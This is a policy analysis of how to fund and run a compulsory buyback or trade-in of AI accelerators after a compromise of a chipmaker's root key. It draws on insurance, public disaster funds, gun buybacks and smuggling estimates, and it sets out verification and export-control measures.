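Some cyber policies cover replacement hardware through what insurers call bricking cover. Coalition's *What is Computer Replacement or Bricking Coverage* says that this pays to replace or restore equipment whose firmware has lost its integrity after a security failure. Coalition developed it partly because property insurers generally don't treat compromised firmware as physical damage. But At-Bay, another cyber insurer, describes bricking as an attack that leaves hardware unusable. Bricking cover might not pay if an authority ordered owners to replace accelerators that still worked, before anyone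 had attacked their systems.

The law firm BLG (2022) explains that cyber policies usually exclude improvements over the old system or pay only part of their cost. An insurer might therefore also refuse to pay the full price of newer Vera Rubin racks, even if Nvidia no longer made the racks they replaced.

An insurance policy could avoid most of these arguments by paying a fixed sum per chip when a named independent body declared the root key compromised. It would suit a neocloud that needed money quickly to keep up its loan payments. It couldn't cover the whole fleet, because investors would still have to provide the money.

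### What have American disaster and clean-up funds achieved?

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is the most useful model for paying quickly and recovering the money later. *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the US government uses the fund to respond to spills and compensate victims, then tries to reclaim the cost from the companies responsible. Most of its money has come from a tax on oil, recently 9 cents a barrel. The fund held $9.6 billion in September 2024 but could spend no more than $1.5 billion on any one spill.

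The cap was far too low for the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, which cost BP and other companies about $67 billion. The cap didn't matter because the companies paid directly. A poorer company might have left most of the bill unpaid, as a small chipmaker might after a root key compromise.

Congress has also let the oil tax lapse repeatedly. It expired at the end of 1994 and didn't return until 2006, by which time the fund was down to $485 million. It lapsed again for all of 2019. The IRS confirmed that it expired again on December 31, 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. A chip levy could lapse too during a long period without a compromise.

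The Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents collects most of its money only after an accident. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this second layer could provide $15 billion. Owners may have to pay a further 5% after that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

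The worst American reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. The second layer has therefore never been used to pay for a disaster. Its money might also arrive slowly, because owners can contribute in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes.

A similar scheme for chips could charge all owners, but only after a compromise. Spreading $35 billion across the rest of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 would cost about $600 per H100-equivalent, or $1,500 for a B300, which is about 2% of the B300's price.

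But Google, which mostly uses its own TPUs, would have to pay billions of dollars if Nvidia lost a key. It might agree if Nvidia's customers promised to do the same for Google. No government could compel every owner worldwide to join. The money would also go mainly to other chip owners, whereas the reactor scheme compensates the public.

The Nuclear Waste Fund shows that a fund can have plenty of money and still fail. American nuclear power companies paid a fee into it from 1983 to 2014 so that the government would build a permanent store for their used fuel. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* reports that by September 2025 the fund had received $21.8 billion from the companies and $37.3 billion in interest and other income. The government had spent $11.5 billion, and $51.4 billion remained.

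The United States still has no permanent store for nuclear waste. Political opposition stopped work at the chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Congress has to approve spending from the Nuclear Waste Fund. The Department of Energy (2025) had about $12 million a year to oversee the programme, including security and maintenance at the site. A chip fund would need a law that released its money as soon as an independent body declared a key compromised.

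### A guarantee for the largest losses

The US government has a permanent source of money for some unpredictable costs. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that Congress created the Judgment Fund in 1956 to pay court awards against the government that had no other source of funding. The fund needs no new vote each year and has no fixed total. A similar law for chip replacements could avoid a delay like that of the Huawei programme, which waited five years for full funding.

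The government could charge makers or owners a fee for this guarantee. It might charge little more than the expected loss, because it could borrow $35 billion after a compromise and repay it over decades. If the annual chance of a compromise were 1%, the fee would be about $350 million a year, far below the likely market price. But investors charge more partly because nobody knows the true chance. If it were 3%, taxpayers would be taking on an expected loss of $1.05 billion a year in return for that $350 million fee.

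Currat and colleagues warn that government support can reduce the incentive to prevent losses. They recommend that private insurers keep some of the risk and that only companies with strong security qualify. For chips, the maker should still have to pay up to an agreed limit, and the guarantee should cover only chips that have a tested spare key or share their key with few other chips.

A levy could then cover only the first bills. If half the reference fleet belonged to companies as indebted as the neocloud with 100 racks, their loan payments in the year after a compromise would total about $3.6 billion. A 1% levy could raise that in about eight months, and the government could then suspend it until the fund needed more. The fund would lend to owners immediately and recover what it could from the maker, while the guarantee paid for the rest of the hardware.

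### Would spare chips be worth more than cash?

Cash is least useful when Nvidia is sold out. If a sudden replacement programme raised rack prices by 10%, it would add $3.5 billion to the hardware bill without making the chips arrive any sooner. A reserve of chips with a different root key would avoid this problem, but storing 500,000 GB300-class chips would tie up $35 billion. The chips would also lose about $7 billion of their value each year, which is 20 times the expected-loss premium at a 1% chance.

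Nvidia could reduce the waste by keeping about a month's output in stock and selling the oldest racks first. The stock would cost about $11 billion to make, so financing it at 10% would cost $1.1 billion a year. Nvidia would also have to delay deliveries once to build up the stock, and it could be left with old racks when a new generation arrived.

The reserve would be most valuable if the authority had to shut down the whole fleet at once. Replacements on hand could cut the value of lost computing from $15 billion to about $3 billion, if crews could install them all immediately. If the yearly chance of such a shutdown is 1%, that $12 billion saving is worth an average of $120 million a year. The reserve would break even only if the chance were about 9%, although a government might pay for it anyway for the extra security.

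Reserved factory capacity would be much cheaper because Nvidia could keep selling everything it made. Nvidia could agree in its contracts that, after an official declaration, up to a quarter of its output would go to replacements at a price fixed in advance. Other customers would accept a few weeks' delay in return for the same protection. If the chance of a compromise is 1% a year, avoiding a 10% price rise would be worth $35 million a year, which is a rough guide to how much to pay for the promise.

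The contracts would also have to cover memory and packaging, or Nvidia might have the right to make the racks but lack the parts. Even with those contracts, deliveries couldn't start for months if Nvidia had to change the chip's circuit pattern.

A small reserve of chips could make sense for hospitals, emergency services and other users that couldn't wait for replacements. Its owner could rent the chips out in the meantime, on condition that tenants give them up at short notice. Keeping 25,000 B300s idle would forgo about $1.9 billion a year in rent at late November 2026 prices. If tenants accepted the condition in return for a 20% discount, the cost would fall to $380 million a year.

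## How should a buyback or trade-in scheme be designed?

For the reference fleet, the best design is probably a compulsory trade-in. Each owner would get a date for the swap, a reserved place in the queue for new racks, and a payment that is lower for older chips and falls with each week of delay. Payments alone would not be enough, because during a shortage they would have to be far above book value, and owners who wanted computing that nobody could monitor might still refuse. The scheme would cost the authority about $22.5 billion if every owner took part and the chipmaker contributed nothing.

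### When does an owner gain by giving up a chip?

An owner gains by surrendering a chip if

*P* + *A* + *qF* ≥ *K* + *S*

In this participation condition, *P* is the payment and *A* is the value of any access to new chips that the owner would not otherwise have. The expected penalty that the owner avoids is *qF*, where *q* is the chance of being caught with the old chip and *F* is the penalty. *K* is the value of keeping the chip, and *S* is the cost of switching.

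When rents just cover owners' total costs, a two-year-old GB300-class chip will earn about $48,000 above its running costs over its remaining three years. Switching to a new chip costs perhaps $2,000, mostly from four weeks offline. If the penalty for keeping the old chip is $100,000 and the chance of being caught is 10%, handing it in avoids an expected penalty of $10,000. Access to new chips adds no incentive because anyone can buy them. The owner therefore needs a payment of at least $40,000 to hand in the old chip.

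A shortage changes this a lot. At the rents of late November 2026, the same chip brings in about $72,000 a year after running costs. Even if rents then halved every year, it would earn about $120,000 before it retired, and four weeks offline would cost $6,000. The owner would accept no less than $116,000 in cash, although a new chip costs only $79,000 installed. If the scheme also let the owner buy a new chip at once, the owner would accept $70,000, because the new chip would earn about $125,000 over five years, $46,000 more than it cost.

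| Owner of a two-year-old chip | Value of keeping it | Cost of switching | Access to new chips | Expected penalty | Smallest payment that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, normal market | $48,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Cloud company, shortage, cash only | $120,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $116,000 |
| Cloud company, shortage, new chip at once | $120,000 | $6,000 | $46,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
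| Owner avoiding oversight, normal market | $98,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| The same owner, with a 50% chance of being caught | $98,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In this example, a guaranteed place in the queue is worth $46,000 per chip, or $23 billion across the fleet. Offering it costs the authority almost nothing, because the loss falls on the customers who wait longer.

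The last two rows describe an owner who would pay $50,000 extra for a chip that no authority can monitor or restrict. This owner values the old chip more because the key was stolen, and a new chip with a working mechanism is a poor substitute. The authority could offer everyone $90,000, but ordinary owners would get $50,000 more than they needed. If it offered only $40,000, it would collect the ordinary owners' chips and leave the rest with the people most likely to misuse them. Better detection is a cheaper way to reach those people.

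Payment changes behaviour mainly among owners who could hide their chips. A hyperscaler would struggle to do so because the locations of its data centres are well known. If it is certain to be caught, a $100,000 penalty and a place in the queue are enough to make it comply without payment. The reasons to pay it anyway are fairness and, in some countries, constitutional law.

### How many owners took part in earlier schemes?

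Gun buybacks are a useful precedent because governments banned working property that people had bought legally, and paid them for it. Australia banned semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns after a mass shooting at Port Arthur in 1996. Owners surrendered about 640,000 guns in the year to September 1997, according to the Australian National Audit Office's report *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme*. The government funded the scheme with a one-off increase in the Medicare levy, an income tax for health care, which aimed to raise about A$500 million, or A$780 per surrendered gun. *The main reforms*, a book chapter on the new laws, explains that owners were to get market value for their guns and that the reforms also included registration of all firearms.

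New Zealand ran a six-month gun buyback in 2019, after attacks on two mosques in Christchurch killed 51 people. By February 2020 owners had handed in or modified 61,332 banned guns. Nobody knew how many banned guns existed, so it is unclear whether that was a good result. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) gives police estimates from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the 61,332 could be nearly all of the banned guns or only about a quarter.

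The result was much clearer for the military-style guns that the police had already recorded. Owners had handed in 67% of these guns, which numbered about 15,000, and another 28% were going through dealer claims, permit applications or special valuations. The other 5% still needed following up. Accelerators are more like the recorded guns than the unrecorded ones, because Nvidia knows how many it made and who first bought them. Records of later sales will be less reliable.

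Canada's gun buyback has had more trouble. Individual owners had from January 19 to March 31, 2026 to declare guns banned since 2020, and they declared just over 68,000, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). The government had budgeted for 136,000, about twice as many, according to paNOW's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). Businesses claimed compensation for another 61,900 in the scheme's second phase. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) later put the share surrendered at 41%, though it may have used a different total.

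A court case may have reduced participation in Canada's buyback. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the ban. The government later extended the amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027, but did not extend the offer of compensation. An owner who thought the ban would be overturned had less reason to fear a penalty and might have chosen to give up the payment and wait for the ruling. A legal challenge to a chip order could have the same effect, so the authority should settle its legal powers before it needs them.

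In 2009, the United States ran a car trade-in programme known as Cash for Clunkers, which gave buyers $3,500 or $4,500 towards a new car if they scrapped an old one that used a lot of fuel. It spent nearly $3 billion on about 680,000 cars in under two months. The first $1 billion ran out in about a week.

Economists mostly judged the 2009 US "Cash for Clunkers" programme a poor stimulus. Li, Linn and Spiller (2013) estimated that 45% of the spending went to people who would have bought a new car anyway, while Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017) put the share at nearly 60%. Mian and Sufi (2012) found that most of the extra sales were purchases brought forward from the following few months. A chip programme would have a different aim, and bringing purchases forward by even a few months would be useful if it removed compromised chips sooner. But the studies show that owners already planning to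 upgrade would be quick to claim, so the scheme should pay them only for the months of use they lose by replacing their chips early.

### Which chips should qualify?

The scheme should list eligible chips by serial number, using Nvidia's records of which ones contain the compromised public key. It should cover only chips delivered before the authority announced the theft. With no cut-off date, a trader could buy chips in compromised racks for parts, at perhaps $4,000 apiece, and claim $48,000 for each chip. Cash for Clunkers dealt with a similar problem by requiring the same person to have owned and insured the old car for at least a year.

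The scheme should not ban all claims by later buyers, because dealers who find forgotten chips in small companies and bring them in help the authority. It could pay these dealers the documented purchase price plus $1,000, with the total capped at what the original owner would have received. The cap would also reduce the profit from a false invoice.

The scheme should set a separate price for unsold stock. In its gun buyback, New Zealand paid dealers roughly the wholesale price for their stock but closer to retail for personally owned guns, so a dealer could gain by passing off stock as a private collection. The police tried to stop dealers from using the public collection events, but the first control failed, and about 20% of dealers had handed in personal items there before the police fixed it. Server makers and distributors holding unsold racks should get what they paid for them and claim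 through a separate office that checks their invoices.

Owners might also try to claim for the same hardware more than once, because a rack, its trays and the GPU modules inside them each have their own price. New Zealand's advisers saw that the parts of some guns could be worth more than the whole gun. Canada tells businesses to hand in registered guns fully assembled and accepts no more than 200 parts from each business, all of which must have been in stock before the ban (Government of Canada's *Compensation model for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*). For accelerators, it would be simpler to pay only once for each GPU serial number. The payment should cover that GPU's share of the rack.

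Broken chips should qualify at a lower price, because a repair shop might get them working again. New Zealand's gun buyback paid 95% of the list price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. Assessors put 58% of the guns in the top group and 2% in the bottom one. Accelerators would be easier to grade, since a short test can show whether a chip works at its rated speed. The scheme could pay the full price on its scale for chips that pass and a quarter of that for chips that fail.

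### How should the price fall?

A fixed price is easy to explain but would attract the oldest, least valuable chips first. Suppose the scheme paid $48,000 for every GB300-class chip. The owner of a four-year-old chip with a book value of $16,000 would gain $32,000, while the owner of a one-year-old chip would lose $15,000. Cash for Clunkers had this weakness. Its payment didn't depend on the old car's value, so owners of the least valuable cars gained most.

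The buyback price should fall with an accelerator's age. The authority should calculate age from the first delivery date in Nvidia's records and assume a five-year life for every owner's chips, so that no owner gains by depreciating them slowly. The scheme also needs a minimum price, because an accelerator can still earn money after its accounting life ends, and an owner offered nothing for it would have no reason to give it up.

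Delay needs a separate deduction. At late November 2026 rents, a chip that stays in service for another week earns about $1,400 after running costs. Ageing alone would reduce the payment by only $300, so an owner would profit by inventing reasons to postpone the swap. A suitable rule would be

*P* = max($8,000, $79,000 × (1 − *a*/5)) − $1,600 × *w*

where *a* is the chip's age in years and *w* is the number of weeks by which the owner misses the agreed date. A chip aged two years and five months would earn about $40,000 on time and $24,000 ten weeks late. The deduction must start from the date when replacements are ready. An owner who is waiting for Nvidia to deliver shouldn't lose money for it.

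The authority should also promise never to raise the price. If owners expected a better offer for the last few chips, many would wait for it. New Zealand did raise 273 payments after people had handed in their guns, mostly because of reassessments or because the police learned more about prices. Its price list also grew from 314 models to 454 during the scheme, which confused some owners. A chip scheme would cover only a few models and could publish a complete list on the first day.

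A single deadline would cause a rush. Owners in Canada's firearms compensation program had declared just over 51,000 guns by March 23, 2026, and more than 67,000 when declarations closed on March 31, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the guns were declared in the last eight days of a ten-week period. Data centres would handle a similar rush badly because they need installation crews and new racks, so each owner should have its own deadline.

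The scheme must also guarantee payment. The Government of Canada (2026) told gun owners that it would process declarations mainly in the order they arrived, while funds lasted. This may encourage some people to apply early, but an owner who sees only an 80% chance of receiving $40,000 will value the offer at $32,000. A first-come, first-served rule would be especially unfair to chip owners whom the authority had scheduled to swap last.

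### Cash or a new chip?

Cash gives owners the most freedom, because they could buy chips from AMD, rent computing from someone else or leave the business. But in a shortage they may be unable to buy anything with it for months, and the participation condition shows how expensive a cash-only offer would become. A trade-in limited to Nvidia's chips would restore computing sooner, but it would also guarantee sales to the company whose key was compromised.

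A voucher would combine most of the advantages of a buyback and a trade-in. The owner could spend it on any accelerator with an uncompromised root key, and it would come with a reserved place in Nvidia's queue. Owners who didn't want new chips could take the same amount in cash. The authority should not let owners sell their places in the queue separately, because a company with no use for new racks could then make a large profit from the shortage.

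If the new rack starts work before the old one is handed over, the owner avoids almost all of the lost computing, which would otherwise be worth about $6,000 a chip at November rents, but might then keep both racks. If the old rack has to go first, the owner bears the risk that the replacement arrives late.

Few data centres have enough power to run thousands of extra racks, even for a month, so the practical approach is for one crew to replace each old rack once the new one is on site. Where a site does have spare power, the owner could leave a deposit and run both racks for a few weeks. The deposit would have to exceed what the old chip was worth to its owner, who might otherwise forfeit it and keep the chip. In the shortage example, that means more than $120,000 per chip.

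### Leased, pledged and smuggled chips

A leasing company may own a rack that sits in its customer's building, so both might claim payment for it. The scheme should pay the legal owner, require the customer's signature before the swap, and let the new rack replace the old one in the lease.

Loans create a similar problem. If the neocloud with 100 racks received its $341 million in cash, its lender could take the $240 million it was owed. If the new racks automatically became security for the old loan, the neocloud could keep its loan on the same terms. The full $341 million would buy 60 new GB300 racks, installed. Alternatively, about 29 Vera Rubin racks, costing $246 million, would restore all the old computing capacity if they performed at their peak ratings. The lender would then have fewer, newer racks as security.

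Smuggled chips are harder to deal with because full payment would reward smuggling, while no payment would give holders little reason to come forward. New Zealand let people without a gun licence hand in banned guns without being prosecuted, but did not pay them. By December 2019, 8.7% of the guns collected had come in under this amnesty. Someone who handed in a working accelerator for nothing would lose far more. The scheme could offer an amnesty and a flat $8,000, which is too little to make smuggling for the payment worthwhile but might attract old or broken chips. People who could prove that they bought smuggled chips in good faith before the cut-off date could receive the normal price. However, most smuggled chips are abroad, where this authority's amnesty might offer little protection.

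### How can the authority be sure that a chip is gone?

After a root key compromise, a chip's attestation may prove very little. Forged firmware could report another chip's serial number, or relay an inspector's challenge over a network to a chip in a different building. The owner could then hand in a broken chip while a working one generated the response. If the stolen key also certified the chips' own identity keys, a thief could claim payment for chips that never existed.

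The authority would therefore need physical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. For a trade-in, inspectors should do this soon after the announcement, long before most owners' swap dates. They should compare the serial numbers on the racks, trays and GPU packages with Nvidia's shipping records, photograph them and seal the racks where possible.

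On the day of the swap, technicians would disconnect the rack from outside networks and test every GPU. A laboratory should also open a random sample and examine the silicon, because a cheat could move a genuine label onto a worthless chip. If 1% of a large batch were fakes, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. Detecting a fraud rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000. Sampling works well against large frauds but would probably miss an owner who kept back only a few chips, so the earlier count is important.

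The old chips should be destroyed on site or taken under guard to a nearby plant for destruction. In New Zealand's gun buyback, a machine at each collection event bent and crushed every gun in three places. The police later moved the guns to another site for shredding, compared the records with the storage crates, and checked the shredded metal for recognisable pieces. The Office of the Auditor-General found no evidence that any guns had gone missing. Cash for Clunkers similarly required dealers to ruin each car's engine before sending the car for scrap.

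Dealers' stock was a weak point in New Zealand's gun buyback. The police handled it through different software, which could not trace individual guns as well, and 144 of 517 dealer claims were still open in February 2020. Large commercial owners would hold most of the accelerators, so a chip scheme's record system should be designed for them first. The records should also be kept secure, because a list of the locations of half a million accelerators would be valuable to a thief. In New Zealand, a contractor's unauthorised change to the system let one user see 436 people's records.

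The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published the most detailed rules for retiring AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries move large groups of chips into monitored sites. Each country would keep a register of the chips' locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

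Article V of the draft counts a broken, surplus or retired chip as a working one until an international technical body has arranged certification of its destruction. The destruction must be supervised, and nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. This is a good rule for a trade-in scheme too. An owner who reported that a chip had failed or gone to a recycler would remain responsible for it, and would get no final payment, until the authority issued a certificate.

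Article V does not require governments to compensate owners, but its notes point out that the United States might use its power to take private property, which would require payment. An appendix on finding chips suggests that governments could buy them or subsidise electricity for owners who move theirs to monitored sites. It adds that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for bringing in groups of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but don't list it as a tool for those of 10,000 or more. That fits the participation condition, because small owners can hide most easily.

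The draft would leave most large data centres in private hands and let the chips keep running under supervision. A government could also keep compromised accelerators running under supervision and rent them out to recover some of its money. For the reference fleet, though, it would need nearly a gigawatt of extra power, because the new racks would be using the old supply. It would be more practical to destroy the chips, except for a small number that the authority might keep for investigators.

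### A scheme for the reference fleet

The following scheme could work if the authority replaces the fleet in stages over 24 weeks and already has the legal power to order the swap.

In the first four weeks, every owner declares its chips and inspectors count those at the largest sites. The authority publishes the price formula and gives each owner a swap date. Owners keep using their old racks until the new ones arrive. The authority pays half when the new racks are on site, to help pay for them, and the rest after the certificate of destruction. The scheme closes to each owner 12 weeks after its swap date, and the owner then faces a penalty of $200,000 for each working compromised chip it still has.

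| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for old chips | $20.0 billion | 500,000 chips at an average of $40,000 |
| Inspection, transport and destruction | $0.2 billion | An assumed $30,000 per rack |
| Allowance for administrative overruns | $0.2 billion | New Zealand's administrative costs nearly doubled |
| Rewards for reporting hidden chips | $0.1 billion | Assumed |
| Reserve for disputes and extra chips | $2.0 billion | 10% of payments |
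| Total | $22.5 billion | |

The New Zealand police expected to spend NZ$18 million on administration for their gun buyback, then raised the estimate to as much as NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 per gun. Even if a chip scheme underestimated its administration costs by the same proportion, they would remain a tiny part of the total, so the authority shouldn't economise on inspectors. It might also lend indebted owners about $300 million to cover a month without rental income, and would expect to recover most of it.

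Owners who wanted 6,944 new GB300 racks would have to add $19 billion of their own, but the machines would have a full five years ahead of them. Those who only restored their old capacity with Vera Rubin racks might spend $17 billion, which is less than they would receive. The authority could limit each payment to the cost of matching the old capacity, but it would need a fair test of real performance, and owners would dispute the result.

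The penalty is essential. In the shortage example, a payment of $40,000 and a place in the queue still leave an ordinary owner $40,000 short of breaking even. If the penalty is $200,000, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to cover that shortfall. For an owner who values secrecy at $50,000 and doesn't want a monitored chip, the chance would have to be 68%. Inspectors could probably achieve that detection rate for a whole rack in a commercial data centre, but not for eight chips in a private building.

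New Zealand collected or accounted for 95% of its recorded military-style guns. If owners surrendered the same share of the fleet, about 25,000 chips, or 63,000 H100-equivalents, would remain, spread among many owners or gathered by a few. Canada collected only half the guns it had budgeted for. At that rate, 250,000 chips would remain and the authority would have about $10 billion left over. It should treat a surplus that large as a sign that the scheme is failing, and spend the money on finding the missing chips.

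## Would owners abroad give up their chips?

Most owners outside the United States would probably give up their chips if refusing meant losing future supplies from Nvidia, but holders of smuggled chips in China almost certainly would not. About a third of the reference fleet might be abroad. On plausible assumptions, roughly 50,000 of the 500,000 compromised chips would still be running after the scheme closed, mostly in places that American inspectors can't easily enter.

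### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to a Singaporean company and train a model for a Chinese one. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip's location, owner and user all matter for a replacement order, because the United States can pressure an American owner anywhere. But the host country decides who may enter the building, and a company renting the chips can only stop renting them.

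Sales records show who owns chips much better than where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity, but these companies don't publish how many chips they keep in each country. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects to build up a foreign country's own computing. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of that revenue. Companies own most of these projects, even where a government promotes them.

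The table applies these shares to the reference fleet. It assumes that a fifth of the hyperscalers' chips are abroad.

| Holder | Share of fleet | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners in the United States | 68% | 340,000 | The remainder |
| American hyperscalers' sites abroad | 12% | 60,000 | A fifth of 60% |
| Foreign clouds and state-backed buyers | 15% | 75,000 | "Sovereign AI" share of revenue |
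| Holders of smuggled chips in China | 5% | 25,000 | Smuggling estimates |

That puts 160,000 chips abroad. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of known computing clusters suggests a slightly lower share, with about a quarter of capacity outside the United States, but it covered only 10–20% of the world's total. If a quarter to a third of chips from all makers are abroad, that would be 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

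The mix would differ for an older fleet. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Chinese companies legally bought Nvidia chips equivalent to about 400,000 H100s, but these were older or deliberately weakened models. Nvidia has not been allowed to sell those companies the GB300.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate in physical chips is 466,000. The smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate includes only Nvidia chips, so their share of Nvidia's total is higher, perhaps 5%.

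The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing on their way to legitimate customers, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about a quarter. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

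Two unproven cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the missing chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

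In its second calculation, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers inside China, an estimated 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The total is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Other estimates are similar. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates capacity at 452,000 H100-equivalents for the period to the end of 2025. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a middle estimate of 10%. The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its own estimate of resales.

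The 5% share may be too high for the reference fleet. A GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it is harder to smuggle than an ordinary server with eight GPUs. However, none of these estimates covers 2026.

### What can US law require after a sale?

American export controls still apply to a chip after it is sold, and a new rule has extended them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put the rule into force on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

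The rule also covers chips in any country if the person moving them knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The rule can apply when somebody changes a chip's use years after the export, even if that person had no part in the original sale.

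Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". So BIS is already using future supplies to influence what owners do with the chips they have.

But none of this makes an owner give a chip back. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought racks in 2025 could apparently keep renting them to local customers, as long as it left them where they are. The Commerce Department could add a condition to new licences requiring the owner to surrender the chips if an independent body declared their root key compromised, but it could not add that condition to sales that had needed no licence. Enforcing the condition would also require help from the host country, because American officials have no general right to enter a foreign data centre.

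### Nvidia's tracking rule and the Senate hearing

Nvidia can impose conditions by refusing to sell to buyers who don't accept them. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped by October 2025.

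Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when its location verification requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Companies may already be under some pressure to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

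The tool depends on attestation, so it could be least reliable just after a root key compromise. Inspectors could still use records from before the theft to work out where to look for each chip. An owner who expected a replacement order would therefore have a motive to stay out of the system.

Location checks based on timing would also have limits. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which cites an account of research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That isn't enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the checks don't reveal who is using a chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that the checks would still produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends that a trusted third party run the system and that inspectors follow up the leads in person.

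On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing chips that Nvidia had sold to manufacturers. He also said that not every customer or country would accept Fleet Intelligence. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, he replied that their customers weren't his, so knowing the end users was "a real problem".

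These admissions matter because Nvidia is the company best placed to trace the chips. But the hearing produced no new count of them, and Huang was the Senate Banking Committee's only listed witness. He said that Nvidia had followed export law and was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

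### What could the United States threaten or offer?

Access to future chips is the strongest leverage while chips are scarce. In the shortage example, access to each new chip is worth $46,000, so a company that planned to buy three new chips for every old one would lose $138,000 per old chip if Nvidia cut it off. The threat is much weaker in a glut, when buyers can buy from AMD or rent what they need.

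Refusing repairs would work slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days. If each had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the fleet would have failed in a year at that rate. But technicians can fix many faults, and Reuters reported in 2025 that small firms in China were already repairing banned Nvidia chips. An owner could also take parts from some racks to keep others running.

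Withholding software would probably achieve even less. The old version would keep working, and owners could get copies of new ones from others. They would lose technical support and some speed improvements, which would matter more to a commercial cloud than to someone running a single large model in secret.

Cloud contracts could be more effective. American AI developers rent computing abroad, and the US government could require its suppliers to use only chips with uncompromised keys. A neocloud that earned half its income from such customers would find it hard to refuse a swap, but one that served mainly local or Chinese companies could ignore the demand.

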